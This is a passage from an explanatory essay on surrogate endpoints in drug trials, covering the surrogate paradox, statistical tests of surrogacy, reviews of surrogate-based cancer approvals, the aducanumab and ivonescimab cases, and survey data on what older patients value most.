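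Among the trials, HDL fits this route best, since the genetic evidence suggests that low HDL accompanies the causes of heart disease without being much of a cause itself. The extra beats in CAST may also fit, because damaged hearts plausibly produce both extra beats and fatal rhythms, but this is a guess, since no trial has removed the beats with a drug that does nothing else. A common cause also cannot explain why more patients died on the CAST drugs, because in this diagram the drug has no effect on death.

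### A drug that treats only part of the disease

Even when a marker is a real cause of death, it may be only one of several. If 10 of 100 patients die, 3 of them through the process the marker tracks, a drug that controls the marker perfectly still leaves 7 deaths.

Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, suggest that a cancer treatment can improve a marker and still harm the patient. Some patients take drugs to shrink a tumor before surgery, and the surrogate is whether a pathologist can still find cancer in the removed tissue. A patient with no cancer left there may still die from tiny deposits elsewhere in the body, which the test does not measure. The drug has then done less good than the marker indicated, and it has done net harm only if its side effects outweigh that smaller benefit.

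### Damage that bypasses the marker

A drug can also improve a marker that truly matters while harming patients in some other way:

drug → marker → survival

drug → toxic effect → survival

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 untreated patients would die, and that the improvement in the marker prevents 30 of those deaths. Then 930 patients survive instead of 900. If the drug also poisons patients at random, it must kill 30 of the 930, or 3.2 percent, to cancel the benefit. The break-even point depends on how sick the patients are. In each row below, the better marker prevents three in ten deaths:

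| Risk of death without treatment | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Share of the remaining survivors that the toxic effect must kill to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 7.0% |
| 10% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.3% |

A toxic effect that is small compared with the benefit in very sick patients can therefore outweigh the benefit in healthy ones. Clofibrate fits this pattern because the healthy men who took it had 30 extra deaths from other diseases, only about 0.6 percent of the group. The toxic effect is inferred from those death counts, because nobody identified what the drug did to the men.

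Rosiglitazone fits this pattern more clearly, at least for heart failure, because it makes patients retain fluid whatever happens to their glucose. In the torcetrapib trial, cardiovascular events rose by 25 percent although lower LDL should have cut them by about 12 percent, so the drug's other effects must have raised them by about 42 percent (1.25 divided by 0.88). The CAST drugs probably fit too, because of their effect on heart muscle that is short of blood.

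Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* that a treatment can do harm this way even when the marker predicts survival perfectly. Suppose a marker equals the number of years a patient will live without treatment. A drug raises every patient's marker by two, but it is also toxic, so treated patients live three years less than their marker indicates. A woman with a marker of 5 would live five years untreated. On the drug, her marker rises to 7, but she lives only four years. Within both the treated and untreated groups, patients with higher markers always live longer, yet the drug shortens every patient's life by a year.

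The damage may also come later than the benefit. Suppose a cancer drug delays a tumor's growth from month 6 to month 12, but the tumor then grows faster, so the patient lives 12 more months instead of 18. She dies at month 24 with or without the drug, but taking it gives her an extra six months of side effects.

Regulators approved bevacizumab for breast cancer in 2008 because, added to chemotherapy, it extended progression-free survival by 5.9 months. Progression-free survival is the time until the tumor grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. Kemp and Prasad report that later trials found substantially more toxicity and no gain in overall survival or quality of life, and that the drug lost its approval for this use in 2011. They write that such surrogates can fail because the tumor grows faster after treatment or because the drug has effects unrelated to the cancer. Either may have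 happened with bevacizumab, but the trial results do not show which.

A drug can also help patients through a route that bypasses the marker. Empagliflozin (Jardiance) improved both blood glucose and survival, but largely for separate reasons. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) presents the drug as a success for surrogates. Approval based on glucose did bring patients a valuable drug sooner, but the case is poor evidence that glucose can stand in for survival.

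### An improvement that exists only in the data

Sometimes the marker only appears to improve. Suppose that a cancer drug does not slow tumor growth. Each group in its trial has 40 frail patients, whose tumors grow at month 3, and 60 others, whose tumors grow at month 9. Side effects make 20 of the frail patients taking the drug leave the trial in the first two months, before anyone has recorded tumor growth.

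Researchers normally count such patients as free of progression until the day they leave, and then drop them from the calculation. This practice, called censoring, is harmless if the patients who leave resemble those who stay, but here they do not. By month 6, the tumor has grown in 40 percent of the 100 patients on placebo but in only 25 percent of the 80 who remain on the drug. The drug appears to delay the disease because it drove away the patients who would have done worst.

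Kemp and Prasad suspect that this happened in BOLERO-2, a trial of everolimus in advanced breast cancer. The drug improved progression-free survival by 6.5 months but did not improve overall survival. Everolimus is markedly toxic, and they found that the delay in tumor growth could disappear under different assumptions about the patients who had left the trial. The result is therefore fragile, but this does not prove that the delay was an artifact.

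### A marker that improves in the wrong patients

Fleming and DeMets's diagrams use one set of arrows to show how a drug affects everyone who takes it. A drug can also improve the marker and harm patients when its effects differ from patient to patient.

Suppose 1,000 patients start with the same marker reading and the same 10 percent risk of death. A drug improves the marker by one unit in 800 of them, but their survival does not depend on the marker. In the other 200, survival does depend on the marker, and the drug worsens the marker by one unit, raising their risk of death to 20 percent.

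| | 800 patients | 200 patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in marker on the drug | 1 unit better | 1 unit worse | 0.6 units better |
| Effect of a one-unit better marker on the risk of death | None | 10 points lower | 2 points lower |
| Change in the risk of death on the drug | None | 10 points higher | 2 points higher |

The drug causes 20 deaths, but a researcher who knew only the averages would expect it to prevent 12, because the marker improves by an average of 0.6 units and each unit lowers the risk by an average of 2 points. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them is a mistake because the people whose marker improves are not the people whose risk depends on it.

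If each patient's risk changes in proportion to the marker, the exact relation is

average effect on survival = (average change in marker × average benefit per unit) + covariance + average direct effect

The covariance measures whether the patients whose marker improves most also gain most from each unit of improvement. In this example they gain least, so the covariance is negative. The product adds 1.2 points to survival, the covariance subtracts 3.2, and there is no direct effect, so survival falls by 2 points. The toxic effects described earlier belong in the direct-effect term. Hidden scarring causes a different error by making researchers overestimate the benefit per unit. Comparing patients with and without extra beats suggested a benefit of 8 points, when the true benefit was zero.

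No trial described above clearly matches this route. ACCORD comes closest, because the extra deaths seemed to be concentrated in patients whose HbA1c stayed high. But nobody knows whether the intensive strategy worsened glucose control in those patients, so the match is a guess.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that reversals of this kind can occur even when a marker meets the standard statistical criteria for a surrogate. In their numerical example, which Yin and colleagues reproduce, an imaginary drug for irregular heartbeats affects survival only through heart rhythm. In 70 percent of patients, the drug raises the chance of a good rhythm from 2 to 99 percent, but a good rhythm raises their survival only from 98 to 99 percent. In the other 30 percent, the drug lowers the chance of a good rhythm from 98 to 79 percent. Of these patients, 98 percent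 survive with a good rhythm and none survive without one. Averaged over all patients, the drug raises the chance of a good rhythm by 62.2 percentage points and a good rhythm raises survival by 30.1 points, yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points.

This route is unlikely to explain the deaths in CAST, even though the example has a similar subject. The trial's open-label phase had already removed most of the patients who would correspond to the hypothetical 30 percent.

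### The surrogate paradox

Chen and colleagues named this reversal the surrogate paradox. To state it exactly, let S be the marker and Y be survival, scored so that higher is better for both. The average causal effect of a treatment is the average result if everyone took it, minus the average result if nobody did. The surrogate paradox occurs when all of these hold:

- The treatment has a positive average effect on S (0.6 units in the example with 1,000 patients).
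- A higher S has a positive average effect on Y (2 points per unit).
- The treatment has a negative average effect on Y (minus 2 points).

Knowing that both links are positive is therefore not enough to know whether the treatment helps.

The paradox can occur without a side effect. In the example with 1,000 patients, the drug harms people only by worsening their marker. The paradox can also occur without a hidden cause like the scarring, which makes the marker a misleading predictor before anyone takes a drug. The two types of patient in the example began with the same marker and the same risk, and the averages would mislead even if doctors could tell the types apart.

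*Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) nonetheless attributes the paradox to unobserved confounders, meaning unmeasured factors that affect both the marker and the outcome. The type of patient counts as one in this sense, since it influences how the marker responds to treatment and how strongly the marker affects the outcome. Yin and colleagues explain that the paradox requires such a factor when the marker has only two values and carries the whole effect of the drug. Without one, the drug's average effect on survival is the product of its average effect on the marker and the marker's average effect on survival, so if both are positive, the drug must improve survival on average.

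If the marker can take three or more values, a treatment can improve it and harm patients even without that factor. Suppose that patients with a marker of 0, 1 or 2 have a risk of death of 50, 10 or 9 percent. All patients are alike and start at 1. The drug moves 90 percent of them up to 2 and 10 percent down to 0, purely by chance. The average marker rises from 1 to 1.8, and a higher marker means a lower risk for every patient. But the average risk of death rises from 10 to 13.1 percent, because moving up to 2 lowers a patient's risk by only 1 percentage point, while moving down to 0 raises it by 40.

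Some researchers define the surrogate paradox more loosely. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) requires only that a better marker be associated with a better outcome, whether or not it causes it. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that such an association does not guarantee that a treatment will affect the marker and the outcome in the same direction. CAST clearly fits the looser definition, but it fits the stricter one only if removing extra beats would in itself help patients, which nobody has shown.

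### Harm that the average hides

A treatment can help patients on average and still kill some of them. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines a version of the paradox for individuals. In its simplest form, the treatment doesn't worsen anyone's marker and a better marker value doesn't harm anyone, but the treatment still harms some people.

In one constructed example, a treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average. It harms 23.5 percent of patients, so it must help 26.5 percent. A regulator who compared only averages would see a modest success and miss the harm. The treatment worsens nobody's marker, and improving the marker harms nobody, so the treatment must cause all of this harm through effects that don't involve the marker.

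One medical example is warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It substantially reduces strokes in people with atrial fibrillation but can also cause serious bleeding, so it may lengthen most patients' lives and kill a few. Stroke is the surrogate for survival in this example, although it is also a clinical endpoint itself.

The general definition allows the marker to worsen in some patients. If the treatment worsens the marker in at most 5 percent of patients, and a better marker would harm at most 2 percent, the individual paradox is present when the treatment harms more than 7 percent. By this standard, the earlier example with 1,000 patients is a paradox only for the average, because the drug worsened the marker in 200 people and all the people it killed were among them.

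A randomized trial can measure a treatment's average effect, but it usually cannot show how many individuals the treatment harmed, because each patient takes either the drug or the placebo. Suppose that 10 percent of patients die on placebo and 7 percent die on the drug. The drug may have saved 3 percent and killed nobody, or it may have saved all 10 percent who would have died without it and killed a different 7 percent. Both possibilities, and any in between, produce the same trial result.

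Ma and colleagues note that a marker may avoid the average paradox in a whole population but still be subject to it in a subgroup, such as older patients. Ruling out the simplest individual version of the paradox gives a stronger guarantee, because a treatment that harms nobody in the population also harms nobody in any subgroup.

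## How is a marker tested as a stand-in, and how many pass?

A regulator has to judge whether a particular marker will mislead for the next drug. Statisticians have proposed three main tests since 1989. Two of them, Prentice's criteria and the proportion of treatment effect explained, need data from only one trial. The third, trial-level surrogacy, requires many trials and has become the usual standard.

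### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a trial of a valid surrogate should give the same answer as a trial of the clinical endpoint to the question of whether the drug has any effect. Let T be the treatment, S the marker and Y the outcome, and let P(Y | S) mean the probability of the outcome among patients with a given marker value. Researchers check four conditions:

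1. The treatment changes the marker: P(S | T) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y).
3. The marker predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Among patients with the same marker value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The fourth condition is the most important. It requires that once a doctor knows a patient's marker, knowing whether the patient took the drug does not improve the prediction of the outcome. In the example with hidden scarring, 3 percent of untreated patients without extra heartbeats died. When the drug had removed everyone's extra beats, 7 percent of patients without them died. Extra beats therefore fail the fourth condition, which correctly rules them out as a stand-in.

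The condition is hard to verify. Researchers need a trial that records both the marker and the outcome, which is the kind of trial a surrogate is supposed to replace. They also have to show that treated and untreated patients with the same marker value do not differ in outcome. A small trial will often find no significant difference because it has too few deaths to detect one.

Even a large trial leaves some doubt about whether a marker is a valid stand-in. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that the fourth condition fails if the drug affects the outcome directly or through something that wasn't measured. Patients with the same marker reading on the drug and on placebo may also differ in other ways, because the marker isn't assigned at random.

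Taken literally, the condition would also exclude useful markers. Statins reduce inflammation as well as LDL, so LDL might fail the condition even though lowering it prevents heart attacks. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a report on drug development by the think tank Institute for Progress, says the criteria proved too rigid because a marker rarely accounts for a drug's whole effect.

### The proportion of treatment effect explained

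In 1992, Laurence Freedman and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no condition with a percentage. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, first as usual and then after adjusting for the marker. If the marker carries much of the effect, the adjusted estimate should be much smaller:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / total effect)

Suppose a drug prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients, but only 0.5 after adjustment. The marker then explains 75 percent of the effect.

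But the formula divides by the total effect, which is usually uncertain. Suppose the confidence interval for those 2 deaths runs from 0.2 to 3.8, and the marker's contribution stays at 1.5. The marker explains 50 percent of the effect if the true total is 3, but 150 percent if it is 1, and a proportion can't exceed 100 percent.

A result above 100 percent can also come from a real side effect. If a drug prevents 3 deaths by improving the marker but causes 2 through a toxic effect, the total effect is 1 death prevented, and the effect after adjusting for the marker is 2 deaths caused. The formula gives 1 − (−2/1), or 300 percent, so a high percentage doesn't always mean that the marker is a good surrogate.

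### Comparing the results of many trials

Both of these methods test whether the marker accounts for the effect of one drug. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether drugs that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. They separated two kinds of association, as *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* explains. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients with a better marker have better outcomes, while trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's average effect on the marker predicts its average effect on the outcome.

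To measure trial-level surrogacy, researchers plot each trial as a point, with the effect on the marker on one axis and the effect on the outcome on the other, and fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on marker

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means the marker predicts every trial's result exactly, and a value of 0 means it predicts nothing.

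A marker can predict which patients are more likely to die without predicting which drugs will prevent deaths. In an invented example, five trials each test a different drug against placebo. In each placebo group, half the patients have a good marker reading, and 4 percent of them die, compared with 12 percent of the other half. In the treated groups, the death rate is also 8 percentage points lower among patients with a good reading than among the rest. A doctor in any of these trials could therefore use the marker to tell which patients were at greater risk.

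| Drug | Increase in the share of patients with a good reading | Expected change in deaths per 1,000 if the drug acts only through the marker | Actual change in deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 8 fewer | 20 fewer |
| B | 15 points | 12 fewer | 4 more |
| C | 20 points | 16 fewer | 16 fewer |
| D | 25 points | 20 fewer | 10 more |
| E | 30 points | 24 fewer | 18 fewer |

If every drug acted only through the marker, the trial-level R-squared would be 1. With the actual deaths, it is about 0.01. Drug A has a second benefit that the marker doesn't capture, and drugs B, D and E cause some harm that it doesn't capture either. Drug D improves the marker more than drug A does, yet it kills patients. Only a comparison across trials could have revealed this pattern.

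In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse based a decision rule on the fitted line. Their surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the marker at which researchers can confidently predict some benefit in a new trial, allowing for the scatter of earlier trials around the line. The fall of 7.1 mm Hg in systolic pressure that Lassere and colleagues calculated for strokes is one such threshold. The five invented drugs have no threshold because a larger improvement in the marker does not predict fewer deaths.

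The method needs many trials, because the R-squared is very uncertain with only a handful. To allow for this, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care accepts a correlation between effects as high only if the lower limit of its confidence interval is at least 0.85, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.72. Most agencies have no such cutoff, according to *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*, by Dawoud, Naci and colleagues.

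They also collected conclusions from published meta-analyses, including these:

| Disease | Marker | Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach cancer, older chemotherapy after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | Acceptable |
| Multiple sclerosis | Relapse rate | Worsening disability | Supported |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older chemotherapy | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | Acceptable |
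| Advanced colorectal cancer, modern drugs | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | Below the usual standard |
| Metastatic breast cancer | Progression-free survival, tumor response | Overall survival | Not a good surrogate |
| HIV infection | CD4 count | AIDS or death | Weak |

The two rows on colorectal cancer cover the same disease, marker and outcome, but different drugs. The relation between marker and outcome weakened when the drugs began to work in new ways, which supports Ellenberg's warning about new mechanisms. Drugs with new mechanisms are often the ones regulators most need to judge.

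### Can researchers rule out harm in a new trial?

Trial-level surrogacy gives an average prediction, but a regulator may care more about excluding the surrogate paradox, in which the marker improves and patients do worse. Statisticians have known since 2002 of three conditions that together exclude it. With the marker and the outcome both scored so that higher is better, they are:

- Untreated patients with a higher marker do at least as well, on average, as those with a lower one.
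- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upward, so that at every cutoff, at least as many treated as untreated patients are above it.
- At every marker value, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated patients.

The first step of the proof raises the untreated group's marker readings to match the treated group's. This cannot lower the average outcome, because of the first two conditions. The second step replaces the untreated outcome at each marker value with the treated outcome. This cannot lower the average either, because of the third condition, and the result is the average outcome under treatment.

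A toxic drug can break the third condition, and a drug that improves most readings but makes a few patients' readings dangerously low breaks the second. Hsiao and colleagues mention newer statistical tests of these conditions but identify two weaknesses. A drug can violate the conditions without harming anyone, and researchers can check them fully only in an old study that recorded outcomes, but the decision concerns a new study that did not record them.

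Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how different the new study would have to be before the treatment did harm. From the old study, they estimate the average outcome at each marker value, with separate curves for treated and untreated patients. They then distort both curves at random 500 times and apply each pair to the marker readings in the new study. They estimate the risk of the paradox as the share of runs in which the treatment does harm.

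Researchers tried this method on two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The old trial supplied CD4 counts and measurements of virus in the blood for 830 patients, and the new one supplied CD4 counts for 352. The estimated probability of harm was 1.4 percent, and 90 percent of the runs showed a benefit of at least 0.41 on the scale used for the virus. With much larger distortions, the results were no longer reassuring. The probability depends on how much distortion researchers consider plausible, which they can't determine from one old study. The outcome, the amount of virus in the blood, was itself a marker, so the example does not show that CD4 counts can predict survival.

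Liu and colleagues take a more pessimistic approach in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). A trial's data fit many patterns of individual benefit and harm, and their method scores a marker under the least favorable pattern it considers. If that pattern includes hidden harm, the score shrinks toward zero, where the marker is no better than having none. This caution makes prediction weaker when the marker is sound. They tested the method on kidney trials, using the change in kidney function at 18 months to stand in for the change at two years. This is an easy test because the marker and the outcome are the same measurement taken six months apart.

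### Surrogates learned by machine

Researchers can now measure thousands of possible markers in one blood sample and search them by computer for the best combination. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* describes a way to do this across several trials. For each gene, the method compares the treatment's effect on that gene's activity with its effect on the outcome, on a common scale. It keeps the genes for which the two effects are nearly equal across trials and combines them into one score. Because genes can match by chance, researchers should choose them in one set of data and test the score in another. The paper applies the method to influenza vaccination, with the antibody response as the outcome.

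A simpler approach is to train a model to predict the outcome from the markers and use its prediction as the surrogate. Margueritte and colleagues show that this can fail because the prediction may rest on a hidden common cause, like the scarring behind the extra heartbeats. Matching the average effect in a past trial is not enough either. If a drug raised some measurement by 10 units and prevented 2 deaths per 100 patients, multiplying the measurement by 0.2 would reproduce the result exactly, whatever the measurement was. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for a score that reproduces the treatment's effect in many kinds of patient at once. In their experiments, this score predicted the real effect better than established methods did. They still have to assume, as Prentice's fourth condition requires, that the drug affects the outcome only through the markers.

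Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, study a similar use of AI predictions. For example, a model might predict the risk of heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors could then record an ECG before and after a treatment and see whether the predicted risk had fallen. For this to work, any effect the treatment has on the risk of heart failure must show up in the ECG, and the model must have learned to detect it. The researchers stress that this requirement is much stronger than accurate prediction, and that nobody can test it without outcomes from treated patients.

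Their remedy is to collect real outcomes for a few patients. If the predictions for those patients are too optimistic by 2 percentage points on average, the researchers subtract 2 points from the estimated benefit. This correction can compensate for a poor model, but its precision depends on the number of real outcomes, and researchers still have to wait for them. The requirement is easier to meet when a model only automates an existing measurement. Dean and colleagues report that the FDA has accepted one such tool for reading liver biopsies in trials.

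### How often do surrogates pass?

Reviews that start with a whole category of trials or approvals are a better guide to how reliable surrogates are than individual cases. A defender of surrogates could object that flecainide, rosiglitazone and torcetrapib were picked because they harmed patients.

One such review, by Ciani and colleagues, found that trials whose main outcome was a surrogate reported larger benefits than trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). If a treatment raised the odds of a good clinical result by 20 percent (an odds ratio of 1.2), a comparable surrogate trial would on average give an odds ratio of about 1.75. Readers who treat the two effects as equal will therefore expect too much. The surrogate trials may still be correct, since a drug can have a large effect on blood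 pressure and a smaller one on strokes. Of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, 107 had a surrogate as the main outcome, and only a third of those reports discussed whether the surrogate had been validated.

A 2024 review in JAMA examined 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. The Institute for Progress reports that 22 of them had no published meta-analysis testing whether treatment effects on the marker were associated with effects on patients. Of the 15 that did, only 3 (8 percent of all 37) showed consistently strong associations.

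Cancer drugs have a longer record because of accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 during the AIDS crisis. Under this program, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease on the strength of a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but it must then run a confirmatory trial. Schnog, Samson and colleagues (2021), in *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology*, summarize what happened after 93 such approvals for cancer between 1992 and 2017:

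| Result of the confirmatory trial | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 19 |
| Trial used the same surrogate again | 19 |
| Trial used a different surrogate | 20 |
| Not yet reported | 35 |

A second result on a surrogate often counted as confirmation. Only a fifth of the approvals, or a third of those with a reported trial, had led to evidence that patients lived longer.

A second review followed 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved based on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, five had been shown to extend survival, 18 had failed to do so in randomized trials, and the effect of the other 13 was still unknown, according to Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues (2022) in *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data*.

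Surrogates may enter cancer care mainly through regular approvals rather than accelerated ones. A 2026 study in JAMA found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates, as RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports. A regular approval does not normally require the company to run a confirmatory trial.

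These reviews only partly answer the charge that the famous failures were hand-picked. They show that weak or missing evidence is common, so the failures did not come from an otherwise well-tested field. But a drug that showed no survival benefit in a trial may still have helped, because the trial may have been too small or patients in the comparison group may have gone on to other effective drugs. The reviews also provide little evidence about how often treatments kill people. Dawoud and colleagues give one example, venetoclax, which delayed progression of the blood cancer multiple myeloma, but patients on it had shorter survival than those in the control group. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens, partly because many companies never ran the trials that would reveal it.

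### Earlier access or proof of benefit?

The case for surrogates is largely that they shorten trials. The Institute for Progress estimates that each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including lost patent protection. Companies may therefore avoid diseases in which patients survive for a long time. The FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92 percent of blood cancer approvals, compared with 53 percent of solid tumor approvals, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. A 2015 study linked the difference in investment to shorter trials and estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

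More investment helps patients only if it produces drugs that work, and an easy but misleading surrogate would attract money too. Estimates of the time saved also differ. Schnog and colleagues cite an analysis in which measuring progression-free survival instead of overall survival saved about 11 months. Trapani and colleagues cite another in which, for a third of the drugs studied, approval on a surrogate came at least four years before anyone published survival results. Both can be true, because the time saved depends on how long patients with a given cancer live.

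Dawoud and colleagues argue that regulators should accept surrogates only for chronic diseases in which a trial of clinical outcomes would take too long. In the meantime, patients with no remaining treatment options could receive experimental drugs through expanded access programs, which do not require the drugs to be approved. They add that the FDA's 2008 demand for heart-safety trials of diabetes drugs produced evidence that mattered to patients without harming research.

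Approving ineffective drugs also costs money. Trapani and colleagues describe a study that found Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $224 million between 2017 and 2019 on four cancer drugs for uses in which they later failed to show a benefit. They also discuss olaratumab, a sarcoma drug that its maker withdrew in 2019 after a large trial found no survival gain. But the small trial behind its approval had reported that patients lived 11.8 months longer, so the mistake came from trusting a small trial and could have happened without a surrogate.

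Both camps want weak surrogates audited, but Institute for Progress also complains that the FDA demands far more evidence for new markers than for old ones. Its main example is bone density. Researchers began the formal process of qualifying it as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in 2013, using data from trials that companies had already run, and the FDA accepted it only on December 19, 2025. Meanwhile, the agency continued to approve drugs on older markers that had never passed such a test. The camps disagree mainly about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing, since waiting may deny patients a drug that works and approval may expose them to one that doesn't.

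### Aducanumab and ivonescimab

In June 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Several trials of other drugs had already tested whether clearing amyloid helps patients, and in a meta-analysis published that year, reducing it had at most a small effect on cognition. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned in protest at the approval. At a list price of $56,000 a year, the drug could have cost Medicare tens of billions of dollars annually, so the government restricted coverage. In 2024, the manufacturer, Biogen, announced that it would stop selling the drug.

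Amyloid has turned out to have some value. Later trials of two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, found that they modestly slowed decline, and the FDA gave both regular approval. These results are consistent with the small effect that the meta-analysis did not rule out. The mistake in 2021 was to treat a large fall in plaque as good evidence of a benefit that patients would notice.

The FDA was stricter with a lung cancer drug in 2026. Summit Therapeutics had tested ivonescimab with chemotherapy in patients whose tumors had an EGFR mutation and had progressed despite a targeted drug. In the trial, HARMONi, adding ivonescimab delayed progression or death by more than two months. Patients on the drug also tended to live longer, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned final analysis. The FDA refused approval on November 15. According to the company, regulators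 judged that the delay in progression or death did not by itself "support a positive benefit-risk profile" (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*). An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026) said the FDA had told the company beforehand that it would need a statistically significant survival gain.

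The company also had a later analysis with longer follow-up. The oncologist Leighl (2026) argues in *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab* that the survival difference is real and that the later data are stronger. Longer follow-up records more deaths, which gives more information. But if a company can keep analyzing a trial until the result becomes significant, its chance of finding a false benefit rises above the stated 5 percent, so regulators give priority to the planned analysis.

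In a separate lung cancer trial, patients on ivonescimab lived longer than those on Merck's Keytruda (Gardner, 2026, *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit*). That trial compared ivonescimab with a different treatment than HARMONi did, so it can't supply the survival result missing from HARMONi. The FDA's refusal will delay a useful drug for patients with few alternatives if the survival benefit in HARMONi is real, but if it isn't, the refusal has spared them the side effects of a drug that only slows tumor growth on a scan.

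## What do patients want, and could an AI mistake the marker for it?

When the FDA asked for proof that ivonescimab lengthens life, it assumed that patients want to live longer. Nearly all do, but many want other things just as much. An AI system that learned its goals by watching medical care could mistakenly conclude that patients want a good marker for its own sake, or that survival is all they want.

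### What patients put first

In 2011, Fried and colleagues asked 357 older Americans to rate four outcomes from 0 to 100: staying independent, staying alive, having less pain and having fewer other symptoms. *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians regarding treatment* (Sathanapally, Sidhu and colleagues, 2020) combined these answers with those from three smaller studies that used the same scale. *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions* (Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) used the scale in a UK survey of people aged 45 or over. The table gives the share of people who rated each outcome highest.

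| Outcome | Fried and colleagues (357 people) | Three smaller studies (153 people) | UK survey (884 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying independent | 76% | 39% | 33% |
| Staying alive | 11% | 30% | 44% |
| Less pain | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Fewer other symptoms | 6% | 15% | 10% |

The share of people who put independence first was far higher among volunteers at three senior centers and an assisted living facility, at 76 percent, than in any other group. Age explains part of the variation. In the UK survey, people aged 65 or over had about 1.5 times the odds of younger people of putting independence first. Unemployed people also differed from working people, with less than half the odds of putting survival first and about three times the odds of choosing relief from symptoms other than pain.

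Rankings also exaggerate the differences in how much patients value these outcomes. The median scores in the UK survey were 98 for staying alive, 97 for independence, 92 for less pain and 87 for fewer other symptoms. Of the 2,454 participants, 64 percent gave two outcomes the same score or left one blank, so the researchers could not rank their answers. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, but others may have valued two outcomes equally.

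Patients who answer in their own words seldom mention survival. In *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults* (Tinetti, Costello and colleagues, 2021), trained staff helped 163 patients with several chronic conditions name up to three goals each. About a quarter of the 459 goals were activities with family and friends. Only one was about living longer, and that patient wanted to see a granddaughter who was due in a few months. The method partly explains this, because staff steered patients toward specific, realistic activities rather than goals like "live to 95".

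In a much larger study with a simpler method, clinicians at US walk-in clinics asked 388,046 patients aged 65 or over what mattered most to them and sorted each answer into a category. *Patient-Centered Priorities for Older Adults in Ambulatory Care* (Schiltz, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49 percent of the answers were about social activities, 21 percent about health, 17 percent about independence and 11 percent about family. The share about social activities rose from 39 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2024. What matters most to people probably doesn't change that fast, so the pandemic or the way clinicians sorted the answers may have affected the figures.

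Patients with atrial fibrillation, whose doctors watch a marker closely, also most often named quality of life, independence and the ability to work as important outcomes, according to *The role of comorbidity and frailty*.

### What patients give up for treatment

Treatment can get in the way of these aims. Older adults with three or more chronic conditions spend an average of two hours a day on healthcare tasks, according to *Guiding Post-Hospital Recovery by 'What Matters'*. In the study by Tinetti and colleagues, 9 of the 16 patients who used insulin called it a burden. One said that adjusting the dose to each glucose reading made it hard to care for a daughter. Another wanted to go out to lunch without the trouble of a midday injection.

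Of the 97 patients on statins, 25 complained of effects such as aching muscles, and only 5 mentioned a benefit or an absence of side effects. Some may have blamed the statin for another drug's effects. Complaints are also a poor guide to whether a statin is worth taking because patients cannot feel the heart attack it prevented.

Many patients accept burdens to reduce a serious risk. In one small study that Sathanapally and colleagues reviewed, 12 of 15 patients said they would refuse a drug for joint pain if it raised their risk of a heart attack by 10 percent. *The Role of Patients' Age on Their Preferences* describes an experiment in which people with diabetes imagined that their blood pressure was too high and chose between treatments. Older patients were less willing than younger patients to add a drug, and they cared less about its effect on their blood pressure. Both groups cared about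 its effect on their risk of dying within five years.

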